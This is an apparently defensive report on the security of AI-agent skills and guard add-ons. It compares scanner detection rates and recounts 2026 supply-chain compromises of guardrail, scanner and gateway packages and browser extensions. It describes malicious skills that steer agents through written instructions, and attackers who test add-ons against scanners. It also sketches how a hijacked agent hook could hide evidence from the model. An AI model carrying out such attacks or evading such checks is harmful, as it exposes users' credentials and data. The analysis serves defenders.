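Guo and colleagues tested ten scanners designed or adapted for skills, two of them in two modes. The malicious set had 3,944 skills. A language model wrote 3,214 of these, and the researchers ran each generated skill in a container, keeping only those whose attack took effect or was refused by the agent. Another 703 came from ClawHub and 27 from the scanners' own test files. The harmless set was the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

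| Scanner | Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (LLM) | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
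| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | Rules | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (static) | Rules | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | Rules | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised recall from 35.6% to 92.7% but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. The model reads a skill's instructions and scripts together and infers the skill's purpose. It also flags many legitimate skills, because they too install helper programs, run commands and request access tokens. Scanners that react only to explicit signs of an attack avoid these false alarms but miss most attacks.

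VirusTotal's false-positive rate is less impressive than it looks. ClawHub was already screening skills with VirusTotal when the researchers took their harmless set from it, so the set contained few skills that VirusTotal would flag. The researchers treated popular, screened skills as harmless without auditing all 4,000, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been correct.

The results depend heavily on the choice of malicious skills. On the 703 real ones alone, VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9% and Snyk's to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's fell to 74.0%. Most of the real skills belonged to a few campaigns that delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the malware-delivery skills. It caught only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials and 3 of the 18 that copied out data. Its 87.9% recall is somewhat reassuring about another campaign like ClawHavoc. But a hostile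 safety add-on would more likely misuse access it openly asks for, so the poor results on stolen credentials and data are a better guide to whether VirusTotal would catch one.

Sentry's full mode caught 97.6% of attacks written as instructions, so the paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Other scanners did perform worse on instructions than on code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those in instructions, and Cisco's static mode caught only 18.7% of those in instructions.

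Other tests show a similar spread. On Wang and colleagues' smaller set of 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, Cisco's scanner had a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 23%. Two rule-based tools flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. Skill-Sec-Scan flagged 40% of the malicious skills and 50% of the harmless ones, and Nova-Proximity flagged 4% of the malicious skills and 25% of the harmless ones.

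Wang and colleagues' detector reached 92% recall with 5% false positives. When they replaced its language model, recall ranged from 70% to 95% and false positives from 5% to 24%. If a registry changed the model behind its checks without disclosing it, the same badge could therefore reflect different error rates.

In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a scanner that doesn't use a language model. It caught 62.4% of 266 malicious skills that they had made themselves, and its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of 2,000 harmless ones. It caught 93% of the skills that copied out data, but none of the 11 that destroyed files, because ordinary clean-up scripts also delete files. It caught about 42% of the 12 that manipulated the agent through written instructions. The last two figures are rough because they are based on so few examples.

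The newest tools still face this trade-off. Zhao and colleagues report an average recall of 95.2% across five language models, but their other figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless skills. *SKILLLITE*, by Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), describes a scanner that uses small models on the user's machine, which would keep private code there. On MalSkillBench, it scored 0.905 on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On malicious skills from real registries, the score fell to 0.807. Both teams tested tools they had built, which tends to make the results look better.

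None of these tests measured ClawHub's whole system, in which a language model weighs the findings of AI-Infra-Guard and VirusTotal. The whole system could do better or worse than its best part. Guo and colleagues paired general package scanners with prompt-injection defences and counted a skill as malicious if either tool flagged it. Several pairs caught every malicious skill, but the pairs with the highest recall often also flagged most of the harmless ones.

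### What a clean result is worth

Even a fairly good scanner gives a weak guarantee when malicious add-ons are rare. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 add-ons and 160 are malicious, which is close to the lowest share in the surveys. Its scanner has a recall of 50% and an assumed false-positive rate of 2%.

The scanner catches 80 of the 160 malicious add-ons. It also flags 2% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or about 2,000, so fewer than 4% of its flags are correct. Of the roughly 97,900 add-ons it marks clean, 80 are malicious, or about 1 in 1,220, compared with 1 in 625 before the scan. Choosing an add-on marked clean therefore roughly halves the user's risk of installing a malicious one.

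In general, if b is the share of malicious add-ons, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the chance that an add-on marked clean is malicious is

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

When b and f are both small, this is close to b(1 − r), so for a user who sees a clean mark, the scanner's recall matters far more than its false-alarm rate. False alarms mainly burden the registry and honest publishers. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each of the roughly 2,080 flags in the example, the reviews would take about 346 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. That workload gives a registry a strong reason to make its scanner less sensitive, which would make the clean mark less reliable for the people who trust it.

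At the rates reported in MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode would miss about 3 of the 160 malicious add-ons and raise about 23,400 false alarms. Snyk's scanner would miss 114 and raise about 2,050. VirusTotal would miss 125 and raise about 100.

The false alarm rate might be lower than this across a real registry. Wang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 5 of 100 popular skills, but when they ran it on 150,108 skills from public registries, manual review rejected only 220 of its flags (about 0.15% of all the skills). Popular skills probably do more than the thousands of short, little-used ones that fill a registry, so they look riskier. But they are also the skills that people install, so the 5% rate is closer to what users will encounter.

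The 80 malicious add-ons left in the example are the half that this scanner handles badly, so scanning them again with it would find few more. Some attackers will have tested their add-ons against the scanner first, and those attackers are likely to be the more capable ones. So a clean mark probably reduces the expected damage by less than it reduces the number of malicious add-ons.

### Why honest guards look suspicious

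Safety add-ons are harder to classify than most software because even legitimate ones monitor commands and search for secrets. An add-on that recognises attacks also has to contain descriptions of them, and a scanner that searches for the same descriptions will find them in the add-on.

The best evidence that this causes errors comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran their tool on the instruction files of 138,133 real skills. It flagged 2,414, or 1.75%. When the researchers read the highest-scoring ones, they found mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners and skills for authorised penetration testing, though they give no exact count. They didn't examine the scripts that came with the skills, where malicious code usually sits, so some of the security tools could in principle have contained something worse than their instructions suggested.

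The ClawHub page for ClawGuard, the scanner that plants a decoy file, also contains conflicting assessments. ClawHub reports that all 66 antivirus engines found it clean. NVIDIA's SkillSpector raised two medium-severity concerns. The first was that ClawGuard runs every ten minutes without specifying exactly which files it will examine. The second, with 92% confidence, was that the user-facing description doesn't disclose the decoy. ClawHub's own overview contradicts this second finding, calling ClawGuard a "disclosed" monitoring skill and telling users to expect the decoy.

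ClawScan's rule about stated purpose is a sensible response to such cases, and it probably prevents many false alarms about legitimate guards. But it has the same weakness as Ge's definition of a malicious plugin, because "security" can justify almost any capability and malicious guards benefit from the same leniency. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to ask narrower questions, such as whether a secret detector needs to send what it finds to a server, and who runs that server.

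False warnings on registry pages also make users more likely to ignore warnings, as a guard's own false alarms do. If four of the five guards a user compares carry a false warning, a correct warning on the fifth won't stand out.

### A genuine name on a malicious file

On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The case shows that a publisher check can do little against an attacker who doesn't publish anything. The extension is an interface to a harness, not a safety add-on, but the same attack could have targeted a safety add-on.

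The altered copy carried the genuine name, Anthropic.claude-code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it collected information about the user's computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. On most machines the remote login would have failed because it needed administrator rights that the extension didn't have. Cursor still warned that uninstalling the extension might not remove everything. The copy was available for about 11 hours and could have reached at most 5,000 users.

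Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, reports that an attacker used a stolen credential to place altered files directly in the cache from which the marketplace delivered extensions. Anthropic had not published the files, and they were never in Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace.

A publisher-identity check could not have stopped this attack, because the attack bypassed the normal upload route, where such a check would have stopped a stranger from uploading an extension under Anthropic's name. The listing correctly named Anthropic as its publisher. A content scan at Open VSX would also have missed the attack, because it would have examined the genuine file.

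The user needed a check on the file itself. The editor could have compared each download with a fingerprint published by Anthropic or Open VSX, or verified a signature that only the publisher could make. Either would have exposed the substitution, provided that the attacker couldn't also replace the fingerprint or the key used to verify the signature. A signature would not have helped if the attacker had taken over Anthropic's signing key. The four harnesses in Plugin4Shell had left out much the same verification step.

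Users also had trouble finding out whether they had the altered file. Cursor first reported one altered version, 2.1.313, and later added 2.1.312. Someone with 2.1.312 who checked only the first notice could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

Cursor had given Fireworks, which trained and ran models for it, access to a collection of past agent sessions. The intrusion began when an attacker obtained the access key. A few of the sessions still contained credentials, which the attacker used to get further into Cursor's systems. A remote audit logger collects similar records from every customer it protects.

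## Case reports: compromised guardrail and security packages

The attackers in the best-documented 2026 attacks on guardrail and security software used stolen credentials, as did the intruder who entered Cursor's systems. In May, an attacker published a malicious version of guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks the inputs and outputs of AI models. Two months earlier, a criminal group known as TeamPCP had altered Trivy, a popular security scanner, so that it stole passwords from the companies that ran it. Those passwords gave access to other projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many AI models.

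### The guardrails-ai release

Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* summarises the maintainers' account of the attack on guardrails-ai, which began when someone stole an employee's GitHub access token, which works like a password for programs. The attacker used the token to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. Those workflows exposed the secrets the company used to release software, and the attacker used these to publish version 0.10.1 on PyPI.

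The release added about 15 lines to one file. Whenever a program on Linux loaded the library, those lines downloaded a second program from an outside server and ran it. The attacker could replace that program without publishing another release, much as AIR rewrote the web page behind its test skill.

*Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an OSV entry from Google's open-source security team, attributes the malicious release to TeamPCP's "Mini Shai-Hulud" worm, which steals credentials and uses them to spread to every package they can reach. According to LiteLLM, the same attack hit more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, so the attackers may not have chosen guardrails-ai for its safety function.

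The maintainers' advisory, republished in CIRCL's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), puts the malicious release at about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the project, which stopped new installations. The advisory describes affected users as those who installed the version on 11 May. But 6 pm in California was 1 am on 12 May in UTC, which many servers use for their logs. Someone in Berlin who searched for installations on 11 May would have found none and could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

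The maintainers told users to go back to version 0.10.0 and to treat any machine that had installed 0.10.1 as potentially compromised. They also told users to replace every credential the machine could reach, including cloud keys and tokens for publishing their own packages, and to check their GitHub accounts for workflows or repositories they hadn't created. Removing the library was not enough, because the downloaded program was separate from it and tried to stay on the machine. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, later listed 0.10.2 as a safe upgrade.

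### What the company's logs could show

The maintainers also reported that their telemetry showed no requests from version 0.10.1 to the company's servers, and that they had found "no evidence of user data exfiltration through our systems" in their logs.

The last three words of that statement limit it a great deal. If the company's logs fully covered its own servers, they could show whether an intruder had copied customers' data from those servers. They could not show what happened on users' machines, because the malicious code contacted the attacker's server directly. Only users, or whoever ran their networks, could check for that traffic.

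The absence of requests from 0.10.1 is weak evidence that few people used it. Using the company's online services through that version would presumably have left a trace, but an application could load the library and trigger the malware without contacting the company. The advisory gives no download count.

Besides checking its logs, the company was due to cancel all customers' API keys for two of its services, Guardrails Hub and Snowglobe, at 2 pm Pacific time on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious release. This was a sensible precaution, since a thief using a stolen key would have looked like an ordinary customer in the logs.

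### Why a scanner could reach publishing passwords

Many software projects use a build pipeline, a series of automated steps that test the code, scan it for known weaknesses, package it and publish it. The publishing step needs passwords, while the scanner mainly needs to read the code, so a careful design keeps the scanner separate from the publishing step and its passwords.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explained that all the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline shared one environment. Every step could read the environment variables, which included long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and container registries. The pipeline also didn't pin Trivy, a security scanner, to a reviewed version. When the pipeline ran a compromised copy of Trivy, that copy could take credentials that a scanner didn't need.

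The malicious Trivy code looked for cloud credentials, server keys, database passwords and the pipeline's own secrets. It then let the real scan run, so users saw the results they expected. A team that checked only whether the scan had finished would have had no reason to investigate.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

The dates and details below come mainly from *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, and from Checkmarx (2026), which sells security scanners.

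1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub and took a privileged access token.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the intrusion and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept their access.
3. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They also altered two GitHub Actions, ready-made pipeline steps through which other projects install and run Trivy. Pipelines that ran the altered code exposed their secrets.
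4. Checkmarx believes that the attackers got into its GitHub repositories the same day with credentials stolen through Trivy. On 23 March, they published malicious versions of Checkmarx's own GitHub Actions and code editor extensions.
5. On 24 March, someone uploaded malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

The compromise seems to have spread from Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM separately. Both name Trivy as the likely entry point, and neither describes the Checkmarx compromise as a step toward LiteLLM.

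The Trivy team contained the 19 March attack in about three hours, although one of the altered Actions remained a risk for about 12 hours. Removing the malicious code did not invalidate the credentials it had already collected, and the LiteLLM releases appeared five days later.

The campaign also continued at other companies because they had not replaced all their credentials. Checkmarx found that the attackers had used credentials left over from March to publish a second set of malicious releases on 22 April. It also assessed that access gained in March led to a malicious plugin on 9 May. Sophos' *Supply chain attacks hit Checkmarx and Bitwarden developer tools* reports that the April attacks also affected the command-line tool of Bitwarden, a password manager. Sophos advised anyone with an affected machine to assume that the attackers had copied the configuration files of AI assistants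 and tool servers, and to replace any secrets in them.

The malware used in the Trivy attack contained TeamPCP's name. Aqua Security points out that another group could have planted the name as a false lead, but considers the attribution plausible because the techniques match TeamPCP's earlier work.

### Version labels and exact commits

Projects that use a GitHub Action usually select its version by tag, a label such as "0.34.0". A tag points to a commit, a saved snapshot of the files, and anyone with enough access to the repository can point the tag to a different commit. A full commit reference, the same kind of identifier used to pin a plugin, depends on the snapshot's contents, so changing the files produces a different reference.

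On 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags of Trivy's main Action and all seven tags of the other. A project that had used one of these tags for years would still have run the malicious code at its next build. The attackers also copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions, so the history looked normal at a glance. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered releases. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers locked the releases after changing them, in which case the badge meant only that the malicious version could no longer be changed.

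Projects that had pinned the Action to a full commit reference before the attack kept getting the original version, but the pin didn't necessarily cover everything the pipeline ran. Aqua Security lists downloads of the 0.69.4 scanner as a separate source of exposure, so these projects could still have fetched the malicious scanner.

Kurmi (2026) reported that every tag of one Checkmarx Action pointed to malicious code while the repository's main branch looked clean, so a user who read the source on the project's front page would have found nothing wrong. Early reports on another Checkmarx Action named a single malicious version, but on 26 March Hartman (2026) reported in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* that all 91 of its tags had been compromised.

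These findings conflict with Checkmarx's assurance to customers, in a summary last updated in June, that the malicious releases "did not override previously published, known safe versions". Checkmarx said the same about the April attacks, where it may well be true. In the March case, the statement could have led a customer who had selected an old version by tag to leave stolen credentials in use.

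Pinning LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 or earlier did protect people who installed it from PyPI, because the attackers added new versions there and left the old ones unchanged. LiteLLM's official container image also pinned its dependencies and was unaffected. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) nevertheless recommends lock files that record a checksum for each package as well as its version, so that the installer can detect a substituted file.

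### How long the LiteLLM releases were available

Published accounts differ on how long users could install the malicious LiteLLM versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the shortest estimate. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, gives a similar figure, and Willison (2026) describes how FutureSearch counted downloads in PyPI's public records. Snyk gives a longer estimate in an article that Red Sky Alliance reposted as *LiteLLM PYTHON*.

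| Account | Time available | What it covers |
| :- | :- | :- |
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | From 10:39 UTC to PyPI's quarantine |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | The period over which it counted downloads |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | From upload to quarantine |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | From 10:39 to about 13:38 UTC |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 5 hours 21 minutes | From 10:39 to 16:00 UTC |

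PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine. It received the first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before any report.

The download counts also support the longer period. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 152 minutes, that is about 780 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700. This fits PyPI's conclusion that 40–50% of installations were not pinned and took the latest version. The same number of downloads over 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, well above LiteLLM's normal total. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes probably covers only part of the period.

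LiteLLM's longest window is still the right one for deciding whether to investigate. By the end of it, PyPI and the LiteLLM team had deleted the packages. It may still miss some cases, because installers keep local copies of packages. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) warned users to clear those copies to avoid reinstalling the malware.

These times help estimate *u*, the chance in the earlier yearly risk formula that a user installs a hostile version before its withdrawal. If that version is available for 152 minutes, a machine that fetches the latest version once a day at a random time has about a 10.6% chance (152/1,440) of installing it. The chance is about 0.35% for a developer who updates once every 30 days, while a pipeline that fetches the latest version every hour is certain to install it. A guard that updates itself constantly is much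 more exposed to a brief hijack than one that waits a few days before accepting a release.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. But on 21 October 2026, its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that was exposed in a public repository in May. The key belonged to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October, an unidentified attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's GitHub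 repositories.

The attacker stole three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval does little if one attacker can act as both people. The signature didn't help either, because it correctly identified LiteLLM's pipeline as the origin of the release.

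The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin. It also found that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. A user who replaced their credentials as soon as they learned of the attack the next morning could have been too late.

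### Hijacks, defects and hooks

In all these attacks, outsiders hijacked legitimate projects, which is one of the four routes to harm. Datadog Security Labs notes that the malicious LiteLLM releases in March came from the real project, not a look-alike. Checking the publisher's reputation would not have helped, because guardrails-ai, Trivy, Checkmarx and LiteLLM had all earned good reputations honestly. Those reputations made the attacks worse by giving the attackers many users to reach.

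Two of the same products have also had flaws that could be exploited without hijacking the products themselves. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* describes one in guardrails-ai versions up to 0.6.7. When a user installed an additional check from Guardrails Hub, the installer ran a script named in the check's description without properly validating it, so anyone able to publish a malicious check could run code on the user's machine.

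On 18 March, six days before the first malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a defect in its guardrail feature that could expose API keys in logs. If a customer's own guardrail returned the full request it had examined, LiteLLM could record the keys in plain text, where administrators and anyone with telemetry access could read them.

The attacks did not depend on the packages' guardrail functions. The malicious code in guardrails-ai ran as soon as a program loaded the library, before the library had checked anything. The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for an unrelated program. The attackers needed only a way to run code on machines that held secrets, and a popular charting library could have served just as well. These cases are therefore strong evidence about the risks of software packages in general, but they don't show that guardrail and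 security packages attract more attacks than other packages.

A hijacked hook inside an agent would add little to the initial theft, because code running under the user's account can already read most of the credentials stored there. The hook would matter more afterwards, because if it remains installed, it can collect the victim's replacement credentials as the agent uses them. The attackers would also still be able to approve and rewrite the agent's actions through the hook.

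A compromised hook could even obstruct the investigation. An engineer at FutureSearch used Claude Code to help find the cause of the trouble with LiteLLM. If the attackers had controlled a Claude Code hook on that machine, they could have removed the malicious file from the results the model read. This did not happen in the reported cases. But malware with the user's privileges could install such a hook, as the project-init skill did, so removing a hijacked package should include checking the agent's settings.

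### Attacks that go unnoticed

A bug in the malware helped expose the March attack on LiteLLM. The malware reached FutureSearch through an add-on for the Cursor code editor that connected an agent to extra tools. The add-on depended on LiteLLM and automatically fetched the malicious version. The bug then made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed.

Version 1.82.7, the malicious version without this bug, attracted less attention. It had been on PyPI for 13 minutes when 1.82.8 appeared, but FutureSearch's first report named only 1.82.8. FutureSearch added 1.82.7 at 12:30 UTC, after the crash had prompted people to investigate. Someone also closed the public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", apparently from a maintainer's hijacked account, while hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

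Better-written malware in a less popular safety add-on could have lasted much longer and might never have produced a case report, so nobody can calculate the yearly chance of a hijack by counting known cases. Known cases are also easy to miscount. GitLab lists a second malware incident for guardrails-ai, dated 19 May, but the entry looks misfiled because its description concerns charting packages on npm.

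The number of victims is also uncertain. As with the Paperclip skills, downloads don't represent separate users, since a single build pipeline can download a package many times a day. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. These figures show how far the malware could have spread, but many of those packages may not have been installed anywhere during the attack.

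In August, new estimates put the damage from the March releases much higher. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although the headline states this as fact. Corgea (2026) gives a figure of roughly 434,000 build pipelines, which it describes as a reconstructed set of exposures. That is more than three times the roughly 119,000 downloads PyPI recorded. Local copies of the package could explain some of the difference, but the estimate may also include pipelines that could have installed a malicious version but never did.

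## Case reports: browser extensions sold as protection

Protective browser extensions long predate guards for AI agents, so they provide a longer record of how such tools go wrong. In December 2024, criminals hijacked an extension that companies used to prevent leaks of confidential data. In July 2025, by Koi's account, the owner of a free privacy extension began copying its users' AI conversations. In both cases, the new code reached users through automatic updates.

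### The Cyberhaven hijack

Cyberhaven sells data-loss prevention software, which monitors where a company's confidential data goes and blocks forbidden transfers. Part of the software is a Chrome extension. News reports at the time put the extension's user count at about 400,000, a figure that doesn't appear in Cyberhaven's own accounts.

The attack began with an email to the extension's public support address. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*, the email warned that Google might remove the extension from the Chrome Web Store for breaking its policies. A link in the email took an employee to a genuine Google page that asked for permission to connect an outside application to the employee's account. The employee agreed, which let the application upload new versions of the extension.

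Cyberhaven's chief executive wrote in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) that the attack had compromised the employee's credentials. Cyberhaven (2024) corrected this in a technical analysis published the same day. Nobody stole the password. The account had multi-factor login and Google's Advanced Protection, but Google showed no login prompt when the employee approved the application. LayerX (2024) also concluded that the attackers needed only the application's permissions. Changing the password might therefore have left the attackers' access in place.

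The attackers added malicious code to a copy of the clean extension and submitted it as version 24.10.4. Google's usual review approved it. Ting gives these times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| :- | :- |
| 25 December, 01:32 | The malicious code becomes active |
| 25 December, 23:54 | Cyberhaven's security team detects it |
| Within the next hour | Cyberhaven removes the malicious version |
| 26 December, 02:50 | The active period ends |
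| 26 December, 10:09 | Cyberhaven notifies affected customers |

The code was active for 25 hours and 18 minutes, including about two hours after the removal, presumably because browsers kept the malicious version until they fetched the clean one. Affected customers waited more than ten hours after the detection for a warning, and some later told Cyberhaven that it had never arrived, had gone to spam or had reached the wrong people. Customers couldn't look up which version their employees had, because only Cyberhaven held that information.

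Only browsers that updated during the active period received the malicious version, so the number of victims was probably well below 400,000. On the compromised machines that Cyberhaven examined, the code targeted only Facebook, collecting access tokens, cookies and advertising account details. A thief with the right cookies can often enter an account without its password. Ting's early statement also named AI platforms as targets, but the technical analysis found only a fixed request to ChatGPT, whose reply the code ignored.

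Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), published on 14 January, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton confirmed that the malicious code could contact the attackers' servers and potentially reach user data through the extension's permissions. The firm also identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign might have compromised. The researcher John Tuckner, quoted by Kowatek, had earlier counted 19.

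The attackers took over Cyberhaven's browser extension, which monitors companies' confidential data, and used it to target advertising accounts. They apparently didn't choose Cyberhaven for its access to that data. An attacker more interested in the companies might have used the same access to do much greater damage.

Cyberhaven criticised the Chrome Web Store for giving publishers few security controls and no way to sign their own extensions. Google has since let publishers choose to sign their uploads. Ting reported that the attackers hadn't obtained Cyberhaven's signing keys, so a signature requirement would probably have stopped this upload.

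### Urban VPN's "AI protection"

Urban VPN Proxy is a free extension advertised as a way to hide users' identity online. According to Koi, version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, added code that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and five other AI services to the company's servers. Koi published its findings on 15 December.

The extension also offered "AI protection", which warned users before they sent a chatbot personal data such as a phone number, and checked the chatbot's replies for suspicious links. Koi found that the copying continued when the user turned the warnings off, and even when the VPN was disconnected. Users had no setting that would stop it.

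Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher. The table gives the user counts that Koi took from the two stores.

| Extension | Chrome | Edge |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Urban VPN Proxy | 6,000,000 | 1,323,622 |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 600,000 | 36,459 |
| Urban Browser Guard | 40,000 | 12,624 |
| Urban Ad Blocker | 10,000 | 6,476 |

The total is just over 8 million, and Urban VPN Proxy accounts for 91% of it. This total is an upper limit on the number of people affected, because some users had the extension in both browsers and others never talked to a chatbot.

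Seven of the eight listings had a "Featured" badge, which the stores give to extensions that meet their standards for quality and design. Koi argues that a person at Google must have either missed the copying code or accepted it. Google could also have awarded the badge before the July update added the code, then left it in place for five months after the update.

### What users had agreed to

Urban VPN disclosed some of this in its privacy policy. The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) reports that the policy was updated on 25 June 2025, two weeks before the new version, and covered AI prompts and replies. The company also wrote in the policy that it disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It shared browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker.

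New users saw a consent screen that mentioned "ChatAI communication" among the data the extension processed to protect them. Users who had installed it before July received the new code without seeing the screen. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) calls the collection "technically disclosed" but far outside what users expected. Malwarebytes sells a competing VPN, but its description fits the documents.

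The store listing would not have alerted a careful user either. On the Chrome Web Store's *Urban VPN Proxy* page, the company declared that the extension handled location, web history and website content. In December 2025, Koi found web history and website content on the listing, but no mention of AI conversations. Chatbot conversations are website content, so the company could copy them without declaring a separate category. Ge's test for malicious plugins has the same weakness when a plugin declares very broad permissions.

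The protective feature may also have helped to justify the collection. The Hacker News cites an anonymous researcher who warned in January 2025 that BiScience and its partners were exploiting an exception in Google's rules. The researcher said they built visible features that seemed to need users' browsing history, so that collecting it would count as necessary. "AI protection" fits this pattern because a feature that checks prompts has an obvious reason to read them, but nobody has shown that Urban VPN added it for that purpose.

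There is strong evidence that the code copied conversations, because it ran in users' browsers, where researchers could examine it. What happened to them afterward is less well documented. Koi writes that the conversations were sold, but it bases this on the privacy policy and did not observe a sale. Antipov reports in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (2026) that neither the amount of data third parties received nor the commercial terms are public.

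### The replies and the removals

Urban VPN had not answered a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* appeared. Urban VPN has since denied covert collection, according to Antipov. Google did not immediately reply to The Hacker News, while Microsoft said it was investigating.

Google removed the badges first, and by 18 December all four extensions were gone from the Chrome Web Store. Microsoft also removed its badges, and the Edge versions were gone by 23 December. Koi could not determine whether Google or the developer had taken down the Chrome listings, because the store doesn't show which of them removed a listing.

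The company stayed in business, and in spring 2026 it launched a new connection method for phones, which Tom's Guide describes in *Urban VPN has released its own in-house protocol*. In late November 2026, TechRadar's *Urban VPN under legal scrutiny* reported that lawyers were investigating possible claims by Californian users. On 3 December, a federal court in California registered Rapoport v. Urban Cyber Security, a proposed class action that accuses the company of secretly intercepting AI conversations and profiting from them. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

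Free VPN extensions remain a problem for Google. Woodhams (2026) reports in *Google quietly purged 362 shady Russian Chrome VPN extensions following TechRadar investigation* that copycats were still getting into the Chrome Web Store after the removal.

### The sale of Nano Defender

In 2020, the developer Hugo Xu sold the Chrome versions of two ad-blocking tools, Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender, because, as Jinn Xiung (2020) reports in *PSA*, he no longer had time to maintain them. The new owner then released updates with malicious code that uploaded browsing data and tampered with users' social media accounts.

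chris.partridge.tech's *help for users* dates the malicious versions to 15 and 16 October 2020. It gives up to about 260,000 users for Nano Defender and 182,000 for Nano Adblocker, and many people may have used both. According to gHacks' *Time to remove Nano Adblocker and Defender from your browsers (except Firefox)*, the new owner could change from outside which information the extension looked for, without releasing another update.

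The Firefox version of Nano Defender had the same name and much the same purpose, but a different maintainer. It wasn't part of the sale, so its users didn't get the new owner's changes. Someone who read that Nano Defender had a good reputation would have needed to know which version the reputation belonged to and who now owned it.

### What carries over to agents

In all these cases, the protective purpose justified broad access. A data-loss tool has to monitor what employees do with data, an ad blocker has to inspect web requests, and a feature that checks prompts has to read them. The same purpose equally justifies letting an agent guard read every tool call.

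The danger from updates also carries over to agent plugins, but how much delaying them helps depends on who made the change. Cyberhaven's malicious version was active for 25.3 hours. Someone who updates every 30 days, at a random time, would have had about a 3.5% chance of receiving it (25.3/720), while a browser that updated daily would almost certainly have received it. With Urban VPN, even someone who updates monthly would have received the new code long before Koi's report. Waiting a few days before updating helps against a hijack, because the real publisher is trying to find and stop it, but does little against a change the publisher wants.

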